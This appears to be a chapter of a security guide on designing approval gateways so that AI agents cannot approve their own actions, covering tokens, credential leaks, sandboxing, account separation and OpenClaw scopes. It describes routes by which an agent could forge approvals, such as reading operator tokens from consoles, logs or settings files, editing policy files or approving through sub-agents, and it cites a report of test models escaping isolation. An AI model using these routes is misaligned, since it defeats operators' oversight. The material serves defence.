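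A refusal should be worded carefully, because the agent will read it and may act on it. According to Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector*, the patched MCP Inspector returns a 401 with a message to use the token shown in the console. This helps a developer who has just started the program, but an agent that can read the console could follow the same message to the credential. On port 7000, the 403 response could instead include a message that request 318 is waiting for the operator and that the agent should report this to the user and stop.

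## Secret tokens and credentials shown only on the operator's console

The gateway on port 7000 has to recognise the operator by something the agent doesn't have. The simplest choice is a bearer token, a secret string that gives its powers to whoever presents it, so it protects approvals only while the agent has no copy.

### Making and checking a token

A token starts as random bytes from the operating system's secure random generator. Ordinary random-number functions are unsuitable because anyone who has their starting value can reproduce their output. If the gateway computes its token from its start time in milliseconds, the result can look like 64 random digits. But an agent that can narrow the start time to a one-hour window has only 3.6 million candidates to try, which takes an hour at a thousand tries a second.

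A program listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, generates a token in the usual way. It takes 32 secure random bytes (256 bits) and writes them as 64 hexadecimal digits, the same length as MCP Inspector's tokens.

The gateway can store a hash of the token instead of the token itself. A hash is a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the token but impractical to turn back into it. If the company had done this on port 7000, the agent would have found only the hash in the configuration file, and the endpoint doesn't accept the hash as a token. A fast hash function such as SHA-256 is enough for a random token, but a password someone made up needs a deliberately slow one, because an attacker can hash millions of likely words and look for a match.

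Hashing the token only helps against an agent that can read the file but not write to it. An agent that can write to the file can make up a token and replace the stored hash with the new token's hash. Under the shared account in the example, the agent can both read and write to the file.

When the operator decides on request 318, the browser sends the token along with the decision, normally in a header. The connection must be encrypted if it crosses a network. The gateway hashes the token and compares the result with the stored hash.

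Comparing tokens can also leak information. An ordinary string comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right. If the gateway compared the tokens themselves this way, a caller who could measure the difference could find the first digit in at most 16 tries, then the second and so on. A 64-digit token would take at most 64 × 16 = 1,024 guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. A constant-time comparison always goes through the whole string. Comparing hashes already removes most of the danger, since changing one digit of a guess changes the whole hash unpredictably, but standard libraries include a constant-time function, so there is little reason not to use it.

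### The chance of guessing

There are 16⁶⁴ = 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.16 × 10⁷⁷ possible tokens of this length. A century has about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so an attacker who makes a billion tries a second for a century makes 3.16 × 10¹⁸ tries. The chance that one of them is right is

3.16 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.16 × 10⁷⁷) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so the chance of guessing it in five tries is 1 in 200,000. That is good enough for many logins, but only because the service stops accepting guesses after the fifth. Without that limit, a program making a thousand guesses a second could try every code in under 17 minutes.

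The service also has to limit how often a caller can ask for a new code. If the agent gets five tries at each of *n* codes, its chance of guessing at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)ⁿ, which reaches one half after about 139,000 codes. At one new code a minute, that takes 96 days. An agent that runs unattended could keep this up, although someone should notice thousands of failed logins in the log long before then.

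A properly generated 256-bit token needs no such limits. If an agent presents a valid one, it has almost certainly read it somewhere.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

An expiry date limits how long a leaked token works, though it adds nothing useful against guessing. In the SE Radio podcast episode *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel points out that API keys, the long-lived tokens that programs use to call services, don't expire by default. He also objects that an API key merges authentication with authorization, so whoever has the key has standing privileges. A single key for both proposals and decisions on port 7000 would have this fault.

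Separate tokens are also easier to revoke. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* notes that an administrator can revoke a static API key without affecting the account that created it. Many services let the administrator set the key to expire after a fixed time or a period of inactivity.

When a token is replaced on a schedule, which is called rotation, the gateway can accept both the old and the new token for a few minutes so that the operator isn't locked out. After a leak, the company should revoke the old token at once, hold any approved action that hasn't run yet, and review every decision that arrived with the token since the earliest time the leak could have begun. The company can't use the log to tell the operator's decisions from the agent's, because both carried the same token.

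Companies should not have a deployment agent rotate the approval token, even though rotating credentials is a routine chore they may want to delegate. The agent would handle the new token before the operator did.

### Printing the token on the console

A new service has to get its first token to the operator. Since its repair, MCP Inspector has done this by printing the token in the terminal. Its README, *MCP Inspector*, shows a 64-digit token on the console, followed by a link that already contains it. Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in a browser, also prints a link with a token when its server starts.

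The method works because the person who starts a program can read its output, while a stranger's website or another computer in the office cannot. The user needs no account and has no password to remember. MCP Inspector generates a new token at each launch unless the user has set one in advance.

The current Inspector prints its token on the console and, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, also inserts it into the web page it serves so that a bookmark or a reload keeps working. The server's Host check blocks websites that use DNS rebinding, but a local program that loads the page can get the token without seeing the console. Jupyter likewise keeps its token in a file in the user's own directory, so that the user can list running servers with their links.

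These are sensible choices for developer tools that mainly have to keep out websites and other machines. An approval gateway shouldn't copy them, because it also has to keep out the agent's shell. It can print the token once, but it must not return the token in a page or save it in a file the agent can read.

Even then, the method works only if the agent can't read the terminal, its scrollback (the earlier lines that a terminal keeps) or any log that captures its output. This condition fails in several ordinary ways:

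- The agent starts or restarts the service from its own shell. The console output comes back to the model as the result of a tool call, with the token in it.
- The service runs in the background, so nobody is watching a terminal and the system saves the output in a log. The Inspector's Docker instructions, also from the Model Context Protocol project, tell users to read the token from the container's logs or fix it in advance with an environment variable. An agent that manages containers can often read both.
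- The operator copies the last screen of output into a chat to ask the agent about an error.
- A helper program reads the console for the user. Glama's *Inspector Scripts* describes one that picks the token out of the Inspector's output and opens the browser with it. The default helper in the same package avoids the trouble by starting the Inspector with authentication switched off.

The port-7000 gateway runs in the background on a server, so printing the token there doesn't work well. The operator can instead generate the token on the laptop, keep it there, and give the gateway only its hash. The server then never prints or stores the token, but it still receives the token with each decision and must keep it out of its logs.

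### Logins that work only at a console

Some administrators allow a powerful account to log in only at the machine's physical console (its own keyboard and screen) or its serial console (a text connection through a dedicated port). This restricts where the machine accepts that account's password. MCP Inspector's token appears on the console but works from anywhere that can connect to the proxy.

An agent can use the Inspector's token as soon as it reads it, but it can't use a leaked password for a console-only account over an ordinary network connection.

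On a rented cloud server, however, the serial console is usually a network service too. The cloud provider opens it to anyone with sufficient rights in the customer's account, and may store recent console output for troubleshooting. If the deployment agent has a cloud credential with those rights, the assessor has to treat the console as within the agent's reach, whether the company uses the console for logins or for displaying tokens.

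### Where tokens leak

Secrets on developers' machines are often stored in several places. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by malware. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine places per secret. Compromised machines may hold more copies than most, and a few secrets with thousands of copies could raise the average. Still, deleting the one copy someone has noticed is unlikely to be enough.

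| Place | How the token gets there | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables | A program passes its variables on to the programs it starts | Start the harness with a short list of permitted variables that includes no approval secret |
| Command line | Someone passes the token as an argument, and other programs can often list running commands | Pass the token through standard input or a protected file |
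| URL | A link contains the token, and browsers and servers record the link | Use a header; if a link is unavoidable, make it work once and expire within minutes |
| Shell history | The shell saves what the user types | Use a program that prompts for the token without recording it |
| Configuration file | The service or its client stores the token there | Store only the hash on the server, and keep the client's copy off the agent's machine |
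| Agent settings | The harness saves an approved command word for word | Don't save a rule that contains a secret |
| Transcript or memory file | The user pastes the token into the chat, or a tool prints it | Enter tokens outside the chat, and revoke any that appear there |
| Service log | The gateway logs whole requests | Leave authentication headers out of the log |

Restricting an agent's shell doesn't always protect environment variables. Microsoft (2026) examined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in automated GitHub workflows. The agent's file-reading tool didn't have the same restrictions as its shell, and it could open a file through which Linux exposes a program's environment variables, including the workflow's API key. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft advises treating a workflow as high-risk if it processes text from strangers and also has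 secrets, a file-reading tool or a way to send data out. It is better to keep an approval token out of the agent's environment entirely.

In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits found that every user and process on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS, including any API keys stored there in plain text. It also found users typing credentials into the chat for the model to pass to a tool, which leaves those credentials in the saved conversation.

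Credentials can also turn up in instruction files, the notes an agent reads when it starts work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* found a real credential in about 0.7 per cent of the files of one common type. In more than eight cases out of ten, a person had typed it in to get something working and then forgotten it. The harness gives these files directly to the model, so the agent doesn't have to search for the secret.

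### Secrets in saved approvals

The largest body of evidence about agent settings files comes from a feature meant to reduce the number of approvals. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. If the rule records the exact command, any password in the command is saved in the file too.

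The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for public copies of this file in early November 2026. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1 per cent) contained at least one real secret. Those 1,122 held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Including older versions of the file, saved agent conversations and a settings file that teams share on purpose brought the total to 2,539.

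Claude Code normally tells Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the file. But it puts this instruction in the developer's personal settings, so a copy of the project on another computer lacks it. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in. Two reports make this doubtful as a general explanation. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that in 539 of 1,105 affected projects, Claude co-authored the change that touched the file. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases and found every secret in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes.

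Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key did. A separate count by GitGuardian covered everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files that people later deleted. It found 31,088 credentials, of which 5,343 (17 per cent) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number of leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and Infobae reports that GitGuardian doesn't know why.

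Both counts cover only published files, so they don't measure how common the problem is on private machines. The unpublished files matter more for an approval service, because an agent working in the project's folder can read a file that was never uploaded. An agent that ran the command has already seen the password, but the saved rule also makes it available to later sessions, other agents and any program that can read the folder. The published breakdowns don't mention approval tokens, but an operator who lets the agent test the approval endpoint with a real token could leave that token in a saved rule.

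The usual remedies address publication and don't affect what the agent can read locally. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the file to each project's own ignore list and rejecting uploads that contain it. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* had already described how the same file also gets into software packages that developers publish.

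Scanning for secrets is also unreliable. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, found secrets in 564 and 643 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, and neither found the secrets in 215 of them. The scanners look for recognisable formats, but a password in the middle of a command often doesn't have one. Designers can make approval tokens easier to find by putting a fixed prefix, such as `approval_`, before the 64 random digits. The prefix doesn't reduce the token's 256 bits of randomness.

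Cybernews also passes on the advice to replace the secret in a command with an environment variable that refers to a secrets manager. This keeps the secret out of the saved rule, but a command the agent runs still has to obtain the value, so the agent may be able to print it. That can be acceptable for a database password the agent needs. The agent never needs the approval token, so no command it runs should refer to it.

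### Tying a token to a key

A bearer token proves only that the caller has the string. A sender-constrained token works only with a private key, so a copy is useless without the key. Internet Engineering Task Force standards specify two ways to bind a token to a key.

RFC 8705 (2020) uses mutual TLS. The service that issues the token puts a hash of the caller's certificate in it, and the gateway accepts the token only on a connection made with that certificate.

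RFC 9449, from 2023, ties a token to a key without needing client certificates. For each request, the caller signs a short proof containing the method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The gateway checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token. It can also refuse a proof that is too old or reuses an identifier.

Suppose the operator's private key is on the laptop, and the gateway is misconfigured to log requests in full. The agent reads the log and gets the token along with an old proof. The proof is valid only for `/approvals/318`, so the agent can't use it for request 319, and it can't sign a new one without the key. With a plain bearer token, the agent could have used the same log to approve every future request.

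The protection mostly disappears if the key is on the same host as the agent. An agent that can read the key file can copy the key as easily as the token and sign its own proofs. A security chip that never releases the key prevents copying, but an agent that can request signatures from the chip doesn't need a copy. The chip still limits the damage, because the agent can't keep signing from another machine after the company has shut it out of this one.

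The signature in RFC 9449 also doesn't cover the message body. On port 7000, the path contains the request's number and the body contains the decision, so the proof covers "318" but not "approve" or "refuse". A compromised web server that forwards the operator's messages could change a refusal to an approval without invalidating the proof.

### A token that resumes a paused workflow

Some approval systems create a new token for each decision. AWS Step Functions, Amazon's cloud service for multi-step workflows, can pause a workflow and produce a task token, a string that identifies the waiting step. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* applies this to human approval. The workflow sends the token to an approval application, which shows the proposed action to a reviewer. When the reviewer decides, the application calls `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure` with the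 token, and the workflow continues accordingly.

The caller also needs AWS credentials with permission to make that call. In the pattern that AWS describes, the approval application holds these credentials, and reviewers don't normally call Step Functions themselves. But developers often give an agent broad permissions in the same AWS account, and if these include `SendTaskSuccess`, an agent that gets the token can resume its own workflow.

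Only the approval application should receive the token. AWS lists three places to send it: a queue that the application reads, a web address that the application serves, or a reviewer's mailbox. The first two work if the agent can't read from the queue or see the application's incoming requests. The mailbox is riskier because the email may contain a link that resumes the workflow for anyone who opens it. An agent with access to the inbox could then approve its own action, just as it could with an emailed code. A safer email contains only a link to the approval application, where the reviewer has to log in.

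If the agent is a step in the workflow, developers should also check what data the workflow passes to it. If the workflow passes its whole state from step to step, that state may include the token. The agent needs only the outcome, so the token should be kept out of the data it receives and any execution log it can read.

A leaked task token does less damage than a leaked general operator token, because it can settle only one request and stops working once the step finishes or times out. It doesn't identify the reviewer. AWS recommends that the approval application record who decided and when with each call, and that an unanswered request normally fail closed.

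## Running the approval service under a separate account or machine

Whether the agent can read a token depends mostly on which account and machine each program uses. Many personal set-ups go beyond the shared account on port 7000 by running the agent under the operator's own account.

### What programs under one account share

An operating system controls which files a program can open mainly by the account the program runs under. An agent that runs under the operator's account can read nearly everything in the operator's home directory, including saved logins. Restricting a token file to its owner doesn't keep the agent out, because the operating system treats the agent as the owner.

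The agent may also be able to inspect the operator's running programs. Linux debugging calls such as `ptrace` and `process_vm_readv` can read another process's memory, and `ptrace` can also change it. Programs under one account can generally use these calls on each other, although some Linux distributions allow this only for programs the caller started. Where the calls work, the agent can read a token that the operator's software keeps only in memory. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the reference for a system that runs agents in sandboxes, lists both among the calls the sandbox blocks.

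Write access is just as dangerous. A shell typically runs a start-up file whenever the operator opens a terminal. An agent that can edit this file can change what the operator's commands do, and the operator may then type an approval password into a program the agent supplied.

### Five levels of separation

| Where the gateway and the agent run | What this keeps from the agent | What still crosses | Cost |
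| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate processes, one account | Almost nothing | Files, saved logins, often memory | Very little |
| Separate accounts | The gateway's files and memory, and the power to stop it | Administrator rights, shared groups, files open to everyone, local ports | File permissions to set up and maintain |
| Agent in a container | Also most of the host's other files, and usually its processes | Mounted directories, shared sockets, the kernel (the core of the operating system) | An image to build and update, and tools missing inside it |
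| Agent in a virtual machine | Also the host's kernel | Shared folders, the control channel to the host | More memory and disk space, and a second operating system to patch |
| Separate machines | Also the gateway's hardware and whole operating system | The network, shared administrators, deployment tools, backups | A second machine to run and monitor |

On a shared server, separate accounts give the most protection for the least work, as long as the agent's account cannot gain administrator rights. Membership of the group that controls Docker, a common program for running containers, usually amounts to administrator rights, because members can start a container with any of the host's directories mounted in it.

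How much a container protects depends on what the developer passes into it. If the developer mounts the whole home directory, the agent can read the token file again. NVIDIA also warns that a process inherits every permission its user ID has on a mounted volume. User 1000 in the container therefore normally has the same access to a mounted folder as user 1000 on the host, who on many Linux machines is the computer's owner.

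The agent needs some channel across the boundary to do anything outside it. OpenShell disables networking in its Docker containers and sends all traffic through a private socket to a supervisor outside. File rules hide the socket from the agent, and the sandbox won't start if it can't enforce them. OpenShell's virtual machines have no network device, only a direct channel to the host.

Separate machines help only if the designer puts the right programs on each. NVIDIA's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* describes a remote set-up in which the gateway and the sandboxes run on a server and the operator's command-line program stays on a laptop. This keeps the operator's own files away from the agent, but the gateway and the agent still share a machine. Even if the gateway ran on a third machine, all three machines would be a single trust domain under Wu and colleagues' test if one administrator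 account controlled them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models under test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. Isolation therefore lowers the risk without removing it.

### Who holds the credentials for the action

Moving the approval gateway to its own machine doesn't help if the production password stays in the agent's account, because the agent can still install a new version itself while its request for approval is pending. The gateway, rather than the agent, should therefore hold the credentials needed to carry out the action, and use them only for requests the operator has approved.

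The company should also change the production password when moving it, because copies of the old one may remain in the agent's logs or settings. Credentials for other systems can also let the agent change production. For example, if every change to the main branch of the shop's code is deployed automatically, an agent that can push to that branch can install software without the production password.

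AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends this division for cloud agents. The gateway checks every tool call against fixed rules before the tool runs, and uses its own credentials to call the service behind the tool. AWS considers rules in the agent's prompt insufficient because hostile text can cause the agent to ignore them.

OpenShell keeps credentials away from the agent even for services that the agent may use freely. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how this works:

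1. The operator stores the real key, such as a GitHub token, in the gateway.
2. The agent's environment contains a placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The agent sends a web request with the placeholder in it.
4. A proxy checks that the network policy allows this program to contact this destination, and separately that the key belongs to the destination.
5. If both checks pass, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. If the key doesn't belong to the destination, the proxy returns a 403.

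The second check matters when the agent is allowed to contact several sites. Even if the sandbox policy allowed uploads to another server, the proxy would not send the GitHub token there. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy for Docker's agent sandboxes.

The proxy can replace a placeholder only in traffic that it handles as HTTP. It also doesn't rewrite responses, so the agent may see the key if a service repeats it in an error message.

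A placeholder hides the key but doesn't limit how often the agent can use it. An agent with a placeholder for the production password could install any number of versions, as long as it sent each request to the right address. For actions that need approval, the gateway has to withhold the key until the operator approves.

### OpenShell and NemoClaw

OpenShell provides and enforces the sandbox, and NemoClaw is a package that configures it for particular agents. Together they keep the operator's decision outside the agent's environment.

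The operator approves or denies held connections in a terminal program that runs on the host machine. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the terminal program shows the destination, the program that made the request and, if available, the HTTP method and path.

The gateway gives each sandbox its own token, separate from the operator's login. NVIDIA warns against mounting the operator's certificate in a sandbox, since the gateway could then no longer distinguish the sandbox from the operator. An administrator would also undo this separation by allowing unauthenticated users. NVIDIA says the gateway then accepts callers without credentials as a local developer, and it restricts this setting to trusted local development and to gateways behind a trusted proxy.

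Approving a connection adds its destination to the sandbox's policy, where it remains, even after a restart, until someone destroys the sandbox. An operator who approves a site so the agent can download one file therefore also allows the same program to connect to that site later.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature that lets the agent ask for a more precise rule through `policy.local`, an address inside the sandbox. There the agent can read its current policy, see recent refusals, propose a rule and wait for the answer. None of the documented calls at this address approves a proposal. A developer approves it with a command on the host, or rejects it with a reason that the agent can use to draft a narrower one.

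In NVIDIA's example, the rule would let one program write to the documentation folder of one code repository. The developer is supposed to judge the request by the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as background. An agent could still describe a broad rule as narrow, but the developer can check that description against the actual rule.

### PegasusAI Studio

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform where agents help scientists build and run large computations on shared research computers. Its design separates users from each other but doesn't separate the agent from its user.

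Each user gets a container, and every process in it, including the agent, runs under that user's identity. The agent has the user's token for the scheduler, which distributes jobs among the computers. This suits a computing centre, because the agent can never use a resource that its user couldn't, and each job counts toward the right person's usage. But the scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's, so its log doesn't show whether the user or the agent submitted a job.

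Approvals rely on the permission prompts built into each coding agent. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. It always has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because editing a shell's start-up file or the agent's own configuration could change what the agent is allowed to do. It also has to ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands.

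This is a sensible rule for a harness and interrupts the user rarely, but it depends on the harness detecting each write and each submission. A script in the project directory runs under the same account and can use the same scheduler token. If the user lets the agent run that script, it could submit a job or edit the start-up file without another prompt. Thareja and colleagues don't describe a separate account or operating-system rule that would prevent this.

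It's unclear from the evidence how often a separate account or machine would matter. In one case study, an agent rebuilt some broken software images with the user's approval and resubmitted a black-hole imaging computation, which then finished all 55 jobs. The paper reports no test in which an agent tried to avoid asking for approval. The platform's users so far have mostly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

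### Protecting the files that set the rules

A policy file determines which actions need approval, so an agent that can edit it doesn't need to forge an approval. The file and its directory should both belong to an account that the agent can't use. On Linux, replacing a file generally requires write permission on the directory, not the file, so an agent with that permission could replace a read-only policy file with its own version.

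The same protection has to cover everything else that determines how the gateway behaves, including its program, start-up settings and update source. Letting the agent read the policy is usually harmless. OpenShell allows this, which helps the agent propose a rule no wider than it needs.

OpenShell sets its file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, and changing them requires a new sandbox. The operator can change the network rules while the agent works, so the gateway must restrict who can make those changes. The agent's own configuration can be less protected. A preview version of NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes a default in which the agent can write to the configuration file of OpenClaw, which runs inside the sandbox. The sandbox's account also owns the stored hash used to detect changes to that file. An agent could therefore loosen any permission rule in the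 file, though the network policy outside the sandbox would still apply.

OpenShell's rules for individual web requests start in a mode that logs violations without blocking them, and AWS offers a similar mode. NVIDIA and AWS recommend trying new rules in this mode first so that they don't break the agent's work. A maintainer should check that the trial has ended before relying on a rule. By default, OpenShell may also skip some configured file rules if it can't apply them. It reports this as a serious finding, and a stricter setting prevents the sandbox from starting in that case.

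### A developer's own laptop

Developers can keep working under their own account and move only the agent to a separate one. They may fairly object to using a separate machine, on the grounds that a personal agent works in their files, with their tools, under their account, and that nobody will run a second server just to approve commands on a laptop.

The cheapest arrangement is a second account on the same laptop, which needs no new hardware and little or no new software. The developer runs the harness under this second account, which has no administrator rights, and shares only the project folder with it. The approval service, the browser and the saved logins stay under the developer's own account.

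A sandbox adds more layers to the same arrangement. In NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, an installer sets up OpenShell's gateway as a service of the current user, while the agent runs in a sandbox.

The agent can still reach the developer's account through the shared folder. If the agent edits a test and the developer runs it, the agent's code runs under the developer's account. The developer should therefore run the project's tests and builds under the agent's account, and be wary of editor settings in the folder that start programs automatically.

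The agent also loses the developer's logins, so it needs its own, preferably with fewer permissions. For a coding agent, this mostly means extra set-up, but it is a much bigger loss for an assistant meant to use its owner's email and browser. A second account can't protect an approval that depends on that email or browser, so approval for such an assistant needs to happen on a device it doesn't control.

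### Port 7000 with two accounts

The company now creates one account for the agent and another for the gateway. The harness and the agent's shell run under the agent's account. The gateway's account holds the database, the log and a secrets file with the new production password and the hash of the operator's token. The administrator owns the policy file, which the gateway can read but not change.

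A software package often contains a script that runs during installation, and the agent may have written it. If the gateway runs the script under its own account, the agent's code can read the secrets file and change the database, which would undo the separation. The gateway should therefore send the package to the production system and let a separate account there run the script.

The maintainer then runs these checks from the agent's account:

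| Check | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| List the account's groups and administrator rights | No administrator rights, and no membership of Docker's group or the gateway's |
| Read the secrets file, the database and the log | Permission denied |
| Edit the policy file, then try to replace it | Permission denied both times |
| Stop the gateway's process | Operation not permitted |
| Send a decision on a test request without a credential | 401, and the request is still pending |
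| Send it again with the agent's own credential | 403, and the request is still pending |
| Log in to the production system directly | Connection blocked or login refused |
| Submit a proposal and read its status | Both succeed |

The maintainer should run the checks through the agent's own shell tool, because a fresh login to the same account may have different groups and environment variables. The test request should be for something harmless, in case the endpoint accepts the decision. Checks on reading and writing should use copies or harmless edits, so that a failure doesn't print the production password into the agent's transcript or damage the policy.

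A file-reading check can also return an error because of a mistyped file name, which a hurried maintainer may mistake for the expected refusal. It helps to repeat these checks from the gateway's account, where they should succeed. The operator should also approve one test installation to confirm that the gateway still works.

The production check needs particular care because both accounts send traffic from the same network address, so a firewall on the production system can't distinguish the agent from the gateway. Unless the server filters outgoing traffic by account, the production system has to require a credential that the agent lacks. The maintainer should also test the agent's other tools, because a tool that runs elsewhere may have its own login.

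These checks cover only the routes someone thought to list, so the maintainer should take the list from the audit and add to it whenever the agent gets a new tool. The checks are worth repeating after every update to the harness or the gateway, since an installer can reset file permissions or add the agent's account to a group.

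## Operator permissions and the rule against self-approval

Once the agent and the operator have separate accounts and credentials, the gateway on port 7000 can tell them apart. It then needs rules for what each may do, including when one program acts on behalf of another.

### Scopes in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent platform with a dedicated scope for approvals, gives every program that connects to its gateway one of two roles. A node is a device, such as a phone or a Mac, that offers commands for the gateway to run. An operator client controls the gateway. *Operator scopes* lists automation and trusted helper processes among the operator clients, so an operator in OpenClaw isn't always a person.

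An operator client's scopes determine what it may do:

| Scope | What it permits |
| --- | --- |
| `operator.read` | Viewing status, logs and sessions |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages and invoking tools, plus everything under `operator.read` |
| `operator.approvals` | Deciding on requests to run a command or use a plugin |
| `operator.pairing` | Admitting and removing devices, and replacing or revoking their tokens |
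| `operator.admin` | Everything above, plus changing the configuration and giving high-risk approvals |

A sixth scope covers the secrets in the voice settings. A client that only submits proposals and reads outcomes needs `operator.write` at most. An assessor checking the agent's scopes for `operator.approvals` should also check for `operator.admin`, which includes it.

The gateway checks that a client has the scope a method requires before passing the request to the method's handler. Some handlers then make a second check, based on what the client wants to approve. In OpenClaw's older system for admitting nodes, for example, `operator.pairing` is enough to admit a node that offers no commands. A node that offers ordinary commands also requires `operator.write`, and one that can run system commands requires `operator.admin`. A junior member of staff with only `operator.pairing` therefore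 can't admit a device that gives the agent a new shell. The newer system requires `operator.admin` for every node, a rule missing from an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*.

A caller without `operator.admin` also can't approve a device's request for scopes that the caller lacks. Without this rule, a client with only `operator.pairing` could admit a second device with `operator.approvals` and approve commands through it. The rule also prevents a chain of non-admin clients from producing a device with a scope that the first client didn't have.

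A paired device without `operator.admin` can approve only requests about its own entry. This resembles self-approval, but the device can't grant itself any permission it lacks. When a device reconnects and asks for broader access, the system creates a new pending request rather than granting the access automatically.

### What these scopes don't protect against

OpenClaw describes its scopes as a guardrail within one trusted domain, "not hostile multi-tenant isolation". For strong separation between people, teams or machines, it recommends separate gateways under separate accounts or on separate hosts. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* treats everyone who has authenticated to a gateway as a trusted operator. It presents command approvals as a way to reduce accidents, not as a boundary between users.

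Shared secrets weaken the scopes further. A gateway can accept one token or password from all its clients, and several of its web interfaces give anyone who presents this secret the full default set of operator scopes, even if they request fewer. On those interfaces, configuring a client to request only `operator.read` does not restrict an agent that has the shared secret. Login methods that identify the caller, such as a trusted proxy, can limit the caller to the scopes requested. An agent should have its own device token and never the shared secret.

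The scopes are still useful because they stop an agent that simply tries the approval call, as the enterprise assistant in Vuppala's anecdote tried the permission endpoint. But they work only if the gateway applies them on every route, and they offer no protection once an agent can use the gateway's own account.

### The rule

A scope is a property of a credential, so it can't by itself prevent self-approval. Suppose an operator who may approve installations also submits one. The operator's credential has the right scope, but the operator is now deciding on their own request. The gateway also has to compare the caller with the requester. An approval counts only if all three of these conditions hold:

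1. The gateway has authenticated the caller.
2. The caller holds the scope for approving this kind of request.
3. The caller is neither the requester nor anything the requester started or controls.

The rule doesn't prevent an agent from withdrawing its own request, which is harmless and can be a separate call.

The third condition needs a definition of "requester", because agents start other agents. Suppose an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent asks to install version 52, and the orchestrator approves. If only the sub-agent counts as the requester, the approval passes, because the sub-agent didn't start the orchestrator. But the orchestrator gave the sub-agent the job, so it is approving its own plan.

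The gateway should therefore trace each request back to the first agent in the chain, which a person or a person's schedule started. The line of descent, D, is the smallest set that contains this first agent and everything that any member of the set started or controls. A caller can approve the request only if it is not in D. An assessor can build D with the same repeated passes used to audit an agent's reach.

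Here, controlling something means being able to determine its answer, whether by using its credential, editing its code or instructions, or replying in its place. Giving it information doesn't count as control. If it did, the operator would belong to D after reading the agent's description of the proposal, and nobody could approve anything.

A gateway can track which agent started which if it issues every agent's credential itself and includes the first agent's identifier in each one. It shouldn't rely on a sub-agent to report its own parent. Control is harder to track because it doesn't appear in a credential. For example, the gateway can't detect that an agent has found the operator's token in a log. The safest default is to give the approval scope only to people, on devices that the audit has shown to be outside the agent's reach, and to use the identifier as a second check.

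### Four cases

A sub-agent fails the third condition even if its only job is to review. A developer might tell an orchestrator to start a "safety reviewer" and give it the approval scope. The orchestrator writes the reviewer's instructions and can start another reviewer if the first refuses to approve. The review may still catch mistakes, but it doesn't count as an approval.

Whether a script using the operator's token allows self-approval depends on who can run or change the script. Suppose the operator writes a script that approves any installation whose tests have passed. If the agent can't run the script, edit it or read its token, the script is outside D. The operator has then decided in advance, and the quality of that decision depends on the tests, which the agent may have written. If the agent can start the script, every approval the script sends is a self-approval, but the gateway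 accepts it because the operator token is valid. Scripts should have their own credentials, so that the log distinguishes their approvals from the operator's.

When an operator approves actions by chat reply, the approval service has to identify the account that sent the reply, and the agent must not be able to use the operator's account. If the service accepts answers only from the operator's account number, a "yes" from the agent's own account has no effect, but the service can't distinguish the operator's replies from any the agent posts through the operator's account. A display name doesn't prove who sent a reply, as the Discord impersonation in *Agents of Chaos* showed.

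Other people in the chat are a separate risk. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55404* describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to the messaging service QQ that let anyone who could see an approval message press its button, even if they weren't an approver. Version 2026.5.18 fixed it. OSV (2026) lists an incorrect authorization flaw in OpenClaw's text-message approvals on Discord. In both cases, a person could have approved the agent's request without the right to do so, so the chat needs the second condition as much as the third.

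A second model can satisfy the rule if the operator sets it up as a separate service with its own account and credential, and the agent can't change the model's instructions. It does not satisfy the rule if the agent starts the model or writes its prompt. Even a separately run model reads text the agent wrote, and hostile text may steer it. If the agent can reliably get approval that way, it in effect controls the model.

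Products differ in how much a model's approval counts. In the Microsoft design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a model can give advice, but its output can't satisfy a stage that requires a human. OpenClaw has an optional mode in which an automatic reviewer sees any command not on the allowlist before a person does. An approval policy should therefore specify whether a person must decide, because a model's approval may be enough if the policy requires only "one approval".

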